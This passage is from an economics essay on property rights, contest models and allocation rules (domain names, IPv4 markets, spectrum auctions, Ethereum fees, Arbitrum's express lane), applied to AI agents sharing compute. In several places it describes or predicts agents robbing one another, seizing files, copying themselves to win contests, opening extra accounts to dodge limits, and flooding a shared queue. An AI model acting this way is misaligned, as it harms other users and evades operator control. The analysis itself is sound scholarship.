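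Demsetz originally replied that such agreements are expensive when many people have to consent and any of them can hold out for more. Private owners usually need to bargain only with the few neighbours they affect. In a later essay, *Transaction Cost and the Organization of Ownership*, he conceded that a commons was the efficient arrangement on the plains, because owning a piece of grassland wouldn't have given anyone control over the animals. He now thought the cost of controlling overuse mattered more than the cost of reaching agreement. He also acknowledged that he had simply assumed the hunters wanted to maximise their wealth.

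With these concessions, the theory no longer favours private property in general. It supports comparing the costs of each arrangement case by case, which most of its critics could accept, though they might add that people also care who gets to take part. *Efficiency and/or Fairness*, a study of the mining codes, finds that the codes were meant to keep mining open to many people while also responding to the economic advantages of larger-scale mining.

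### A simulated gold rush

Kimbrough built a computer model to find out how the nature of a resource affects the rules that develop around it. In each simulation, 2,000 simple agents search for a resource on a grid of 2,500 claims. Each agent has three fixed traits, which determine whether it will invade other agents' claims, defend its own, and take sides in its neighbours' disputes. The neighbours who are willing to get involved settle each dispute by majority vote, and every agent that takes part uses up some of its resources. Agents that run out of resources leave, and their replacements are more likely to have whichever traits are common at the time.

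Kimbrough varied three things. The resource was either spread evenly or concentrated in a few rich claims, as in records of the actual gold rush. It either ran out or renewed itself. The cost of living was either normal or doubled, which made the resource scarcer relative to need. After 100 runs of each combination, he estimated, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of agents with each trait.

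| Change | Invade others' claims | Defend their own | Take sides in disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | −3.2 | +1.4 | +3.5 |
| Renewable | No clear effect | +2.6 | −6.2 |
| Scarce | +6.1 | +9.0 | No clear effect |

The effect of an even spread supports Clay and Wright, since agents have less reason to take a neighbour's claim if it is no better than their own. Scarcity made agents more willing both to invade and to defend. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Demsetz, in which greater value leads to more secure rights, but it fits Umbeck's point that people try harder to steal what is worth more.

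The results changed when Kimbrough let the traits evolve for longer. After ten generations, invasion had nearly disappeared where the resource was scarce, renewable and evenly spread, but was common where the resource was plentiful and otherwise the same. The short runs would suggest the opposite effect of scarcity. In all eight combinations, hardly any agents were still willing to intervene in other agents' disputes, probably because they lost something by intervening and gained nothing.

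The model also requires an agent that invades claims to side with other invaders, which may have discouraged intervention. Its agents don't consider what they would gain from a fight. The long-run results in particular may depend on such details. The effect of an uneven resource is easier to trust because the historical record agrees with it.

### Predictions for AI agents

The theory and the frontier evidence suggest several predictions about AI agents, none of which the evidence above tests directly.

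Exclusive rights should appear early in compute because metering is cheap. A scheduler can already count how long each job runs and refuse the next one, roughly as barbed wire kept cattle out of wheat fields. If metering cost 10 on the crowded cluster, 54 of the 64 saved would remain. The rights should be strongest on clusters that are busy most of the time. If the three firms' cluster is crowded for only one week in twelve, a limit that saves 64 in that week saves an average of about 5 a week. A permanent system that cost 10 a week would then cost more than it saved, but one that the operator could switch on before the film deadline would be worthwhile.

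Shifting value should therefore favour short-lived rights over permanent ones. Demsetz noticed that farming peoples who had to leave their fields empty for years after each harvest commonly recognised property in the crop but not in the land. The land would have needed guarding for years while it produced nothing. Agents might likewise respect each other's running jobs but not claims to idle chips. Any reservations they do recognise may lapse quickly if unused, as claims did at Jackass Gulch.

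Exclusive rights should be weaker where use is hard to trace. An agent can send requests to a website through many accounts, or pass on a copied file without leaving a record that the owner can see. Like the animals of the plains, such resources take a lot of effort to track, so one might expect shared limits or no effective rule at all. Data is also non-rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves no less for others, so keeping others out may not prevent any waste.

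Kimbrough's model and the gold rush also suggest that agents will take over each other's claims more often when a few claims are worth much more than the rest. Identical chips, for example, should lead to fewer takeovers than a set of accounts in which a few have unusually high spending limits. If agents have as little reason to intervene in others' disputes as those in Kimbrough's model did, the operator will have to do the policing.

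Operators could test some of this much as Hornbeck tested the effect of fences, by introducing metering on some crowded clusters before others and comparing total output. A useful test would also include clusters where the agents share a single limit. If those clusters did equally well at a similar cost, the gain would come from preventing overuse, and individual rights would be only one way to do that.

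## Taking resources versus producing them

Where nobody meters chips or guards files, an agent can get more by doing more work or by taking what others have. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares this choice to a race, which a runner can win by going faster or by tripping a rival. Economists use the term "appropriation" for the effort that goes into taking or defending resources. In models of appropriation, each party decides how much of its resources to divert from production, whereas in the Hawk-Dove game it can only fight or give way.

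### Two agents with 100 hours each

Suppose the delivery firm's agent and the film studio's agent each get 100 hours of chip time a week. An hour of work yields one unit of results. An agent can also use its hours to take the other's results or guard its own. Nobody enforces any claims, so all the results are up for grabs. If the agents spend F₁ and F₂ hours on fighting, the first gets a share

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

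This formula is called a contest success function, and m measures how decisive fighting effort is. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes it as the most commonly used form. One can also read p₁ as the chance of winning everything, and the two readings are equivalent for an agent that cares only about its average result.

If m is 1 and both agents fight for 10 hours, they produce 180 units and get 90 each. But if the delivery agent fights for 30 hours, it gets three-quarters of the remaining 160 units, or 120. The studio's agent then has a reason to fight more as well. Both stop increasing their effort when another hour of fighting would gain them no more than it costs. If both are spending F hours, one more hour raises an agent's share of the 200 − 2F units by m/(4F). It also leaves one unit less to share, of which the agent would have received half. So the agents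 settle where

m(200 − 2F)/(4F) = 1/2, which gives F = 100m/(1 + m)

| m | Hours each spends fighting | Units each ends up with | Share for an agent that fights twice as hard as its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 | 54% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 89% |

The agents lose a fifth of what they could have produced when m is 0.25, half when m is 1, and three-quarters when m is 3, and neither ends up ahead of the other. Each would get 100 units if they could make a binding agreement not to fight. An unenforced truce can't last under this formula, because when neither agent is fighting, either one can take everything by fighting for even a minute.

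### How much a small lead matters in software

The value of m on a cluster would depend largely on how the scheduler resolves competing requests. If it picks requests at random, an agent that submits two-thirds of them gets about two-thirds of the slots, so m is 1. If the first request to arrive wins, an agent that is consistently a millisecond faster could win nearly every time, so m is very high. If each firm gets an equal share regardless of how many requests it makes, m is roughly zero. An operator could therefore reduce wasteful competition by switching from first-come, first-served to random selection, and reduce it further by giving firms equal shares.

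Attacks on accounts and files are harder to classify. Someone with a stolen password may get everything in the account, but m depends on how reliably a bit more effort decides who succeeds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a higher m can represent a contest with less luck. If finding a flaw is mostly luck, m could be low even though the winner takes all. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions in 2006, and *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, examines the problems of estimating them.

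The formula may also be wrong for some contests. It depends on the ratio of the two efforts, so an agent that spends 2 hours against its rival's 1 has the same advantage as one that spends 80 against 40. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that success could instead depend on the difference between the efforts, which is the other main family of formulas. Whether peace is possible depends heavily on which family applies.

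### When peace can hold without property rights

Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that two parties may not fight even if they meet only once and nobody enforces any rights. A difference formula makes it easy to see how this could happen:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

The parameter k measures how much an agent's share rises with each hour it fights beyond what its rival does. Suppose k is 0.008 and neither agent is fighting, so each gets 100 units. If one agent then fights for 10 hours, its share rises to 52%, but the total falls from 200 units to 190. It ends up with 98.8 units, less than the 100 it would get by continuing to work. In this example, neither agent gains by starting to fight as long as k is no more than 0.01.

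It also depends on the agents being similarly productive. If one produced four units an hour and the other still produced one, they would have 500 units to share. The less productive agent could fight for 10 hours and get 52% of 490, or about 255 units instead of 250. It would gain by fighting because those 10 hours would have added only 10 units to the total, while its larger share would apply to the other agent's output as well as its own.

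Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asks instead whether a situation with some fighting can last. He defines anarchy as a kind of order in which people, with no authority over them, seize and defend resources. It lasts only if extra fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, meaning m is low enough, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to "amorphy", in which there is no structure.

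The agents in the table above reach a stable balance even at m = 3 because they get a fresh 100 hours every week that nobody can take. Hirshleifer's contestants, by contrast, fight over the resource base itself, so the losers may be unable to carry on. His condition about income could also matter on the cluster. If each agent had to earn 30 units a week to pay for its hosting, neither could survive on the 25 it gets at m = 3.

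In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) distinguish weapons from fortifications and look for conditions under which nobody invests in weapons and all claims are fully secure. For example, suppose an agent spends D hours protecting results worth 100 hours of work, and an attacker that spends A hours can take a share θA/(θA + D), where θ measures how effective attack is compared with defence. If θ is 0.1, 10 hours of defence are enough to make attack pointless. An attacker that spent 5 hours would take only 4.8 hours' worth of results. If θ is 1, the same attack would take 33 hours' worth, and the defender would need to spend 100 hours to make attack pointless.

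Claims are therefore secure only if defending them takes little effort, the defender acts first, and the attacker can see the defences. Encryption and access controls can make defence very easy, which is a reason to expect agents' files to be safer than claims in the model where each agent has 100 hours. A shared queue doesn't have these protections.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contestants often catch up with richer ones in these contests, because they have reason to put relatively more into fighting. Suppose the studio's agent has 140 hours, the delivery agent has 60, and the ratio formula applies.

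| m | Hours the richer agent fights | Hours the poorer agent fights | Richer agent's result | Poorer agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 73 | 60 | 43 | 24 |
| 5 | 76 | 60 | 49 | 15 |

At m = 0.25, the poorer agent ends up with more than the 60 units it would have under secure property. At m = 1, both agents are worse off than under secure property, though they end up equal. At m = 3, the poorer agent puts everything it has into fighting and still ends up with less than the richer agent. The richer agent gets 64% of the results, having started with 70% of the hours. It increases its share only when m is higher still, reaching 76% at m = 5. Hirshleifer likewise found that the paradox reverses once fighting is decisive enough.

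Productivity can be a disadvantage too. If both agents have 100 hours and m is 1, but one does four times as much useful work per hour, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations give the more productive agent only a third of the results. It fights for about 42 hours and its rival for 83, because it gives up four times as much output as its rival for each hour it fights. On the cluster, a well-designed agent could therefore end up with less than a badly designed one that spends most of its time grabbing files.

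These results require that the agents' outputs add together and all go into a common pot. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that differences in wealth may not level out if the agents' work is complementary or has diminishing returns. An agent that can keep most of what it makes would also have less reason to fear being productive.

### Anarchy in the laboratory

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten students play a game for 30 rounds, with each student choosing in every round to be a predator or a producer. Producers divided their time between producing and defending, while predators only took from producers. The instructions gave these roles and activities neutral names. Duffy and Kim set the payoffs so that theory predicted seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence.

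In three other sessions, an eleventh student set how much time all producers had to spend on defence, and earned the same as a producer. In theory, this student would choose 80%, just enough to make predation unprofitable, and everyone would produce. Each would then earn $1.20 a round, compared with the $0.60 for predators and $0.41 for producers predicted under anarchy.

The students came close to both predictions. In the last ten rounds without the eleventh student, an average of slightly more than seven students were predators, and producers spent 56% of their time on defence. With the eleventh student, defence took an average of 79% of producers' time, and there was less than one predator per round on average. Anarchy sometimes broke down completely. In one session, producers spent little time on defence, and in two rounds all ten students chose to be predators, so there was nothing to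 take.

The eleventh student acted as a very limited kind of government, one that couldn't punish anyone or take anything for itself and did well only when producers did. The experiment shows how much a group can gain when somebody coordinates its defences, but not how a ruler with other interests would behave. Even with this coordination, producers spent four-fifths of their time on defence. The students in charge sometimes tried lowering that to 70%, hoping everyone would keep producing, but had little success.

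Duffy and Kim also summarise two earlier tests of the theory. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) had pairs of people divide their endowments between production and appropriation. People produced less when the rules favoured appropriation, and under some rules the income gap between the richer and poorer partner narrowed, as the paradox of power predicts. Carter and Anderton (2001) had one player choose a level of defence before the other decided whether to attack. The amount of predation changed with its effectiveness, as theory predicted.

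In an experiment described in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), participants could specialise in producing one good and trade it for others, but they could also steal freely. Some groups still came to respect property by organising themselves, realising what they could gain from trade, persuading each other not to steal, and showing by their actions that they meant it. Giving people private means of protection made the results worse on average. In a classroom version described in Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010), students openly took each other's things, then teased and scolded one another in a chat room until they played fair.

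A follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, compared people with simple software agents that reciprocated and made small adjustments towards higher earnings. The agents behaved like people when the software protected property, but not when theft was possible. In five of six sessions, people invented "mutual taking", in which each partner lets the other take goods, so that theft becomes a form of trade. The agents adopted this convention once the researchers made it available to them. This fits the barter experiments with reinforcement learners, where finding a way to exchange was harder than continuing to use it.

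*Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) also found that people can move away from taking. Many participants first tried to take resources. The owner could resist, but both then lost something. Over time, these participants shifted to giving voluntarily and getting something back later, although the instructions hadn't suggested it.

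People's past experience seems to matter. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, found that participants with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at building trade between three simulated villages. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compared people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries with more trust or a greater sense of safety were more likely to refrain from theft at the start, and put more into production. Models of appropriation can't account for such differences because they assume that everyone responds to the same payoffs in the same way.

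### Artificial Leviathan

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them would live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same development among nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early language model.

Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, donate or rob. The target of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it from others. When every other agent had submitted to one agent, directly or through a chain of superiors, Dai and colleagues called the result a commonwealth.

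All four runs with the standard settings ended in a commonwealth. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before the commonwealth to 4% after it, and resisted robberies fell from 31% to 1%. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and offers to trade rose from 13% to 23%. Agents that could remember only one day took over 90 days on average to submit to a single ruler, compared with 21 days in an example run with the usual memory of 30 events.

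However, the rules made much of this outcome likely. Concessions were permanent, and when a superior conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it. Groups could therefore merge but never split. Subordinates were instructed in their prompts not to resist or act against their superior, which by itself would eliminate most resisted robberies. The prompts also limited whom agents could rob once a commonwealth existed.

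The prompts also contributed to the initial war by describing the agents as self-centred, free of ethical restraint and eager for glory, and by suggesting robbery as a way to get food early on. Hunger doesn't explain the fighting, because 10 units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent needed.

The simulation also doesn't test how agents divide their resources between production and fighting. Strength was fixed, so an agent could choose whether to rob but not how much to put into fighting. A robber's chance of success followed the difference formula above with k = 1, applied to strength instead of hours. Most agents were close in strength, and even a gap of two standard deviations gave the stronger one only a 60% chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's theory, such indecisive fights would go with lasting anarchy. A hierarchy formed anyway, probably because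 one concession bound an agent forever.

Subordinates also lacked secure property during the peace, because the sovereign could take any amount of their food or land at any time. Skaperdas had already noted that parties can cooperate while one dominates the other.

*Artificial Leviathan* is open to a broader criticism. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the norms of language-model agents can't be inferred from payoffs alone, because instructions and training determine what the agents treat as being at stake. It cites an experiment in which agents could spend resources to punish others. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

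Later simulations used newer models but also changed the game, so they don't replicate Dai and colleagues' result. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) let agents attack each other or share energy, and found that different models used different strategies. Agents gathered around two rich patches and formed separate groups with their own habits, but the paper doesn't report a single ruler. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents played a repeated security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. Letting them communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points, which fits the chat room better than submission to a sovereign.

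None of this shows whether language-model agents would spend 50 of 100 hours fighting when m is 1. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published study comparing language models with people in Tullock contests, which use the ratio formula.

### What changes when the contestants are software

The models fix the number of contestants, but an agent may be able to copy itself. With more than two parties, each one's share is its F^m divided by the sum of everyone's. Suppose m is 0.25 and two agents each fight for 20 hours. If one splits into four copies that fight for 5 hours each, the copies together get 74% of the results instead of 50%. Splitting makes no difference at m = 1, and it reduces the agent's share at m = 3. So the indecisive contests that waste the least effort are also the easiest to exploit with copies, unless the operator counts all copies as one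 party. *Production Conflict Models* adds that an extra agent can increase total output if it also produces, but only adds another fighter if the parties are competing for a fixed prize.

Agents can also hide what they are doing. In Grossman and Kim's theory, fortifications deter attackers that know about them, and Duffy and Kim's eleventh student announced the level of defence before anyone chose a role. A firm may keep its security measures secret because the details would help an attacker, but it then has to fend off attacks that a visible defence would have deterred. An agent that copies a file unnoticed also gives the victim no chance to respond.

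Most clusters have an operator that can switch an agent off, so they aren't anarchies in Hirshleifer's sense. If the operator can tell who started a fight, the threat of losing an account could deter agents much more than the threat of retaliation by another agent. But the operator may not share the producers' interests. It might charge for each hour of chip time whether agents use it to work or to fight. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes replacing a single authority with rules written into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. Such a contract could withhold payment from an agent that broke a rule, but it would need a reliable way to detect that the agent had cancelled another's job on a cluster elsewhere.

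Finally, some agents have the same principal. If the delivery and studio agents worked for one firm, that firm would bear the whole loss from their fighting and could tell both to stop. They might still fight if the firm rewarded each only for its own results. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model groups whose members compete with each other while cooperating against outsiders. Less productive members have the advantage within a group because they give up less by fighting, but more productive groups have it over other groups because they can mobilise more resources. A firm with many productive agents could therefore dominate the cluster even if its least productive agents took the most from its other agents.

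## Who gets a scarce digital resource first

An operator can prevent some of this fighting by deciding in advance who gets each resource. This rule is called the initial allocation because it settles who holds a resource before any trading. On the three firms' cluster, the scheduler could give an idle chip to whichever agent asks first. It could also require agents to prove they need the chip, draw lots, let an administrator choose, or sell the chip to the highest bidder. Governments and internet organisations have tried all five methods on scarce digital resources, and have often had to fix or replace the one they started with.

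### Domain names

A domain name such as example.com can have only one holder at a time, and it usually goes to whoever registers it first and pays a small annual fee. This rule takes little work to run because nobody has to decide who deserves a name. But in the 1990s it allowed speculators to register the names of well-known companies and offer to sell them to those companies, which became known as cybersquatting.

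WIPO (2025), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, traces the remedy to 1999, when it created the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy. A trademark owner can now take over a domain name by showing that it is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant acted in bad faith. First come, first served is still the default, so someone who registered their own surname for a family website would normally keep it, even if a company had the same name.

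Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) puts WIPO's caseload at 6,282 in 2025, up from 6,168 the year before. Squatting may not be growing, though, since GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that decisions across all five dispute services fell very slightly. WIPO has resolved over 80,000 cases in 25 years, which is few compared with the hundreds of millions of registered names. But a complaint takes money and effort, so many owners of minor trademarks probably don't file one.

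A dispute procedure also acts only after someone has registered the name. In one of WIPO's 2025 cases, a registrant had nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account by using a misleading name. For new top-level domains (endings such as .com), trademark owners and others can object before anyone gets the ending, including in the round that was due to open in April 2026. That is practical for a limited number of valuable endings, but it would be far too slow for ordinary names.

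### Internet addresses

Computers find each other on the internet by numerical addresses. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which most networks still rely on, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In the early days, organisations could get huge blocks of them with little more than a request. NRO's *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (2025) lists 92 of the 256 largest blocks, each with nearly 17 million addresses, under the old central registry instead of one of the five regional registries that later took over.

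The regional registries asked applicants to show that they needed the addresses for their networks. These needs tests slowed the flow of new addresses but didn't recover the ones that early holders had left idle. Geoff Huston, a long-time analyst of the address system, warned of the problem in 1994 and blamed poor management of the addresses more than their limited supply. He quotes the warning in *IPv4 address markets* (2021).

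The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. North America's registry had none left by 24 September 2015, according to ARIN's *IPv4 Transfer Market* (2016). When Europe's registry was handing out its last small blocks, SIDN's *RIPE NCC sweeps up the last IPv4 scraps* warned readers not to open an account just to get one, because the blocks would be gone before the registry processed their application.

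Registries had previously let addresses change hands only in cases such as one organisation taking over another's network. As the shortage approached, they began to let holders transfer unused addresses to others, which created a market. The market gave people a new reason to pass a needs test. Huston (2026) reports in *IP Addresses Through 2025* that between 2019 and 2021 some holders kept newly granted addresses for the required two years or so and then sold them.

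An IPv4 address cost just under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. By January 2026 the average had fallen to about $22, and one block of 262,144 addresses sold for $9 per address. Huston expected prices to fall further and advised buyers to wait. But the broker IPv4.Global's *IPv4 Pricing Data* (2026) shows prices levelling off in February and then recovering. CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026), a sponsored post by the same broker, puts the average price per address at about $14 in the largest blocks and $24.20 in the smallest.

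The market has done fairly little to undo the early grants. Transfers since 2012 add up to 342 million addresses, or 9.3% of the total, counting some addresses more than once. The share of allocated addresses that nobody announces on the public internet has fallen from 38% in 2003 to 16%. But two of the largest drops came when the US Department of Defense began announcing addresses it had held for decades, and when Amazon began announcing 81 million it had acquired earlier. Huston concludes that the market hasn't been very effective at bringing idle addresses back into use.

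American organisations still hold 43.7% of all IPv4 addresses, or 4.67 per US resident, compared with 0.03 per person in India. In 2025, they passed on about 6.3 million more addresses than they received, only 0.4% of what they hold. These figures are based on where holders are registered, which can be misleading. The Seychelles, for example, has 68.5 addresses per person.

Sharing addresses probably relieved the shortage more than trading them did. Most home and office devices now take turns using a public address, and Huston estimates that more than 30 billion devices share about 3 billion addresses.

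### Radio spectrum

Radio signals on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may transmit where. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to hold hearings where rival applicants argued that licensing them would best serve the public interest. Coase's *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) argued for using prices instead. The government could sell the rights or even give them away, as long as holders could trade them. Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Coase asks why officials should choose between the police, a taxi service, an oil company and a film studio that wants "to keep in touch with its film stars".

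The US government took decades to accept the idea of auctioning spectrum licences. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett attributes the delay partly to regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters, which they could no longer do if they sold licences to the highest bidder. The FCC began to replace hearings with lotteries in 1981. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, though not for radio and television stations, and the first took place in 1994.

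Lotteries were quicker than hearings, but they attracted people who wanted a licence only to resell it. Suppose a licence is worth 100 and an application costs 1 to prepare. People gain on average by applying until there are 100 applications, which together cost as much as the licence is worth. A telephone company may still end up with the licence, but it has to buy it from the winner, who gets the money instead of the public.

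Auctions are now the normal way to assign radio spectrum licences. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that auctions have saved the US about $17 billion in economic losses, though they call this a rule of thumb. The most recent FCC auction closed in June 2026 and raised $3,572,889,200 before discounts, according to the agency's notice *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Seven bidders won all 200 licences. Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* shows that Verizon paid 89% of the total for 82 licences, and that the three national carriers won 194 of the 200.

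The same licences also show how an auction can fail. They had been unused since 2014, when the winning bidders withdrew or didn't pay (FCC, 2026). Neenan (2026) notes in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* that the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Until Congress restored it, the FCC couldn't have resold the licences without special permission. The FCC now has to set up its next auction by July 2027.

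### What trade can correct

Coase's work is famous for the idea that when rights are clear and trade costs nothing, a resource ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who started with it. Who gets a resource first may therefore seem unimportant if holders can trade.

Suppose a slot on the cluster is worth 100 to the studio's agent and 60 to the delivery firm's agent, and the delivery firm's agent gets it first. The studio's agent can buy it for 80, which leaves each of them 20 better off. If finding each other, agreeing on a price and making the transfer cost 10 in total, the sale is still worthwhile. If they cost 50, the slot stays with the delivery firm's agent and 40 of potential value is lost. An auction at the start would have given the slot to the studio's agent without a second deal.

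Trade can fail for other reasons. The delivery agent might demand 110 because it doesn't know what the slot is worth to the studio. If the studio needed 32 chips from ten different holders, each could hold out for more because the other chips would be of little use without its own. Even when trade is free, the initial allocation determines who gets the money. In this example, the delivery firm received 80 only because it was first.

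### Ten agents race for one slot

A first-come, first-served rule gives every claimant a reason to spend money on being first, even though the winner doesn't pay for the resource itself.

Suppose ten equally capable agents want a slot worth 100 to each. They can spend money on speed, for instance by renting a server closer to the scheduler or sending more copies of each request. An agent's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. This is the contest formula from the previous section with m = 1, except that the prize is fixed.

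If each agent spends 5, each has a 10% chance of winning and can expect to make 10 − 5 = 5. But an agent that spends 10 while the others still spend 5 has a chance of 10/55, or 18%, and can expect to make about 8. The others then have a reason to spend more as well. In general, if every agent spends k, one more unit of spending raises an agent's expected winnings by

100 × 9k / (10k)² = 9/k

Each agent stops at k = 9, where one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Together they have spent 90, and each expects a profit of only 1. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) derives the general result that N equal competitors together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize.

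| Agents in the race | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

If it also costs an agent 1 to enter, ten agents together spend as much as the prize is worth, and an eleventh has no reason to join. The race is less wasteful if everybody knows that one agent is much faster than the rest, because the others have little reason to try. Money spent on servers that have no other use is wasted, but a fee goes to somebody else.

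### Space on a blockchain

Software agents already run races like this on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions. A blockchain adds transactions in batches called blocks, and each block has limited space. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, measures this space in "gas", a unit of computation. Users originally attached a bid to each transaction, and whoever assembled the block normally picked the highest bids. Users had to guess what everybody else would offer, and they often paid too much.

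In August 2021, Ethereum adopted a proposal by Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) under which the software sets a "base fee" that every transaction has to pay. The fee rises after a block that used more gas than the target and falls after one that used less. Feist (2022), in *Exponential EIP-1559 explainer*, gives the rule as

next fee = current fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

The target at the time was 15 million units of gas, and a block could hold at most twice that. If the base fee is 20 and a block is full, with 30 million units, the fraction is 15/120, or 12.5%, so the next base fee is 22.5. After ten full blocks in a row, the fee would have more than tripled, and many users would have decided to wait. According to Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ*, a short rush therefore leads to bigger blocks as well as higher fees. The software destroys the base fee, so block producers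 can't profit by filling blocks with fake transactions to push it up.

A pricing rule like this can be hard to change once people have built things around it. In October 2026, developers postponed a test of Ethereum's next upgrade that would have included a gas limit of 200 million, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*. Smith (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* that the upgrade may not arrive until 2027 because changing the gas required for various operations could break or disrupt thousands of existing blockchain programs.

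### Bots that pay for a head start

The base fee limits which transactions get into a block but doesn't decide their order, and going first can be worth a lot. If a coin is cheaper on one exchange than another, the first trader to notice can profit by buying it on one and selling it on the other, which may leave no profit for the next trader. Automated trading programs, or bots, compete for these opportunities.

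Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions in bulk and then records them on Ethereum, used to handle them strictly in order of arrival. Delivery delays are partly random, so a bot could improve its chances of arriving first by sending many copies of the same transaction. Copies that arrived too late failed but still incurred a fee. Capponi and Zhu show that, under simple assumptions about these delays, a bot's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent, just as in the race between the ten agents. The fees go to the platform, so most of the 90 isn't lost outright, but the failed copies take up space that others could have used.

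On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning the use of an "express lane" for transactions, one minute at a time. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. *TimeBoost* (2025) explains that if nobody bids above the minimum price, Arbitrum processes transactions in order of arrival, as it did before.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks for two months before and two months after the change. Duplicate transactions fell on Arbitrum relative to the others, and revenue rose. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, their estimates imply that duplicates fell by roughly 36% to 44%, after adjusting for trading volume and fees. This suggests the bots shifted some spending from copies to bids, as the theory predicts.

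*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) followed the auctions until April 2026 and came to a much less favourable conclusion. It argues that the auction largely moved the spam from the ordinary queue to the express lane. Three companies won 99.74% of the 494,608 rounds, and 30% of express-lane transactions failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%.

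The two studies are compatible because Capponi and Zhu counted duplicates in the first two months, while Messias and Ferreira Torres counted failures of every kind for a year. A transaction can fail without being a duplicate, for instance if prices have moved by the time it arrives.

The later data also show that resale can weaken an auction. Winners used the express lane in only about 11% of the blocks they had paid for, which left room for a company called Kairos to win rounds and sell access by the transaction. From February 2026, Kairos won about 91% of rounds, and the two trading firms that had dominated until then seem to have become its customers. Resale may have made better use of the lane, but it left few serious bidders. The average price of a round fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6. The auctions had raised about $7.1 million by then, and they would probably have gone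 on to raise more if the two firms had kept bidding against each other.

### What carries over to AI agents

A language-model agent can take seconds to respond, so it would lose a race against a simple bot. But it could write or rent one, and would have the same reason to as a human trader. Even without special tools, the agents in Anthropic's shared-queue experiment flooded the queue with repeated requests.

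Drawing lots among requests that arrive within, say, ten seconds of each other would remove most of the advantage that faster agents have. But each firm would have to be limited to one ticket, because its agents could otherwise open more accounts to get more tickets.

| Rule | Can software apply it within milliseconds? | What a firm could gain from extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Yes | More attempts to be first, and a way around limits on each account |
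| Proof of need | Only if nobody has to check the claims | More applications, each with its own story |
| Administrative choice | No | Little, if the administrator knows who is behind each account |
| Lottery | Yes | More tickets |
| Auction | Yes | Usually nothing when one item is for sale, but a way around purchase limits |
| Posted price, such as the base fee | Yes | Nothing, unless there are purchase limits |

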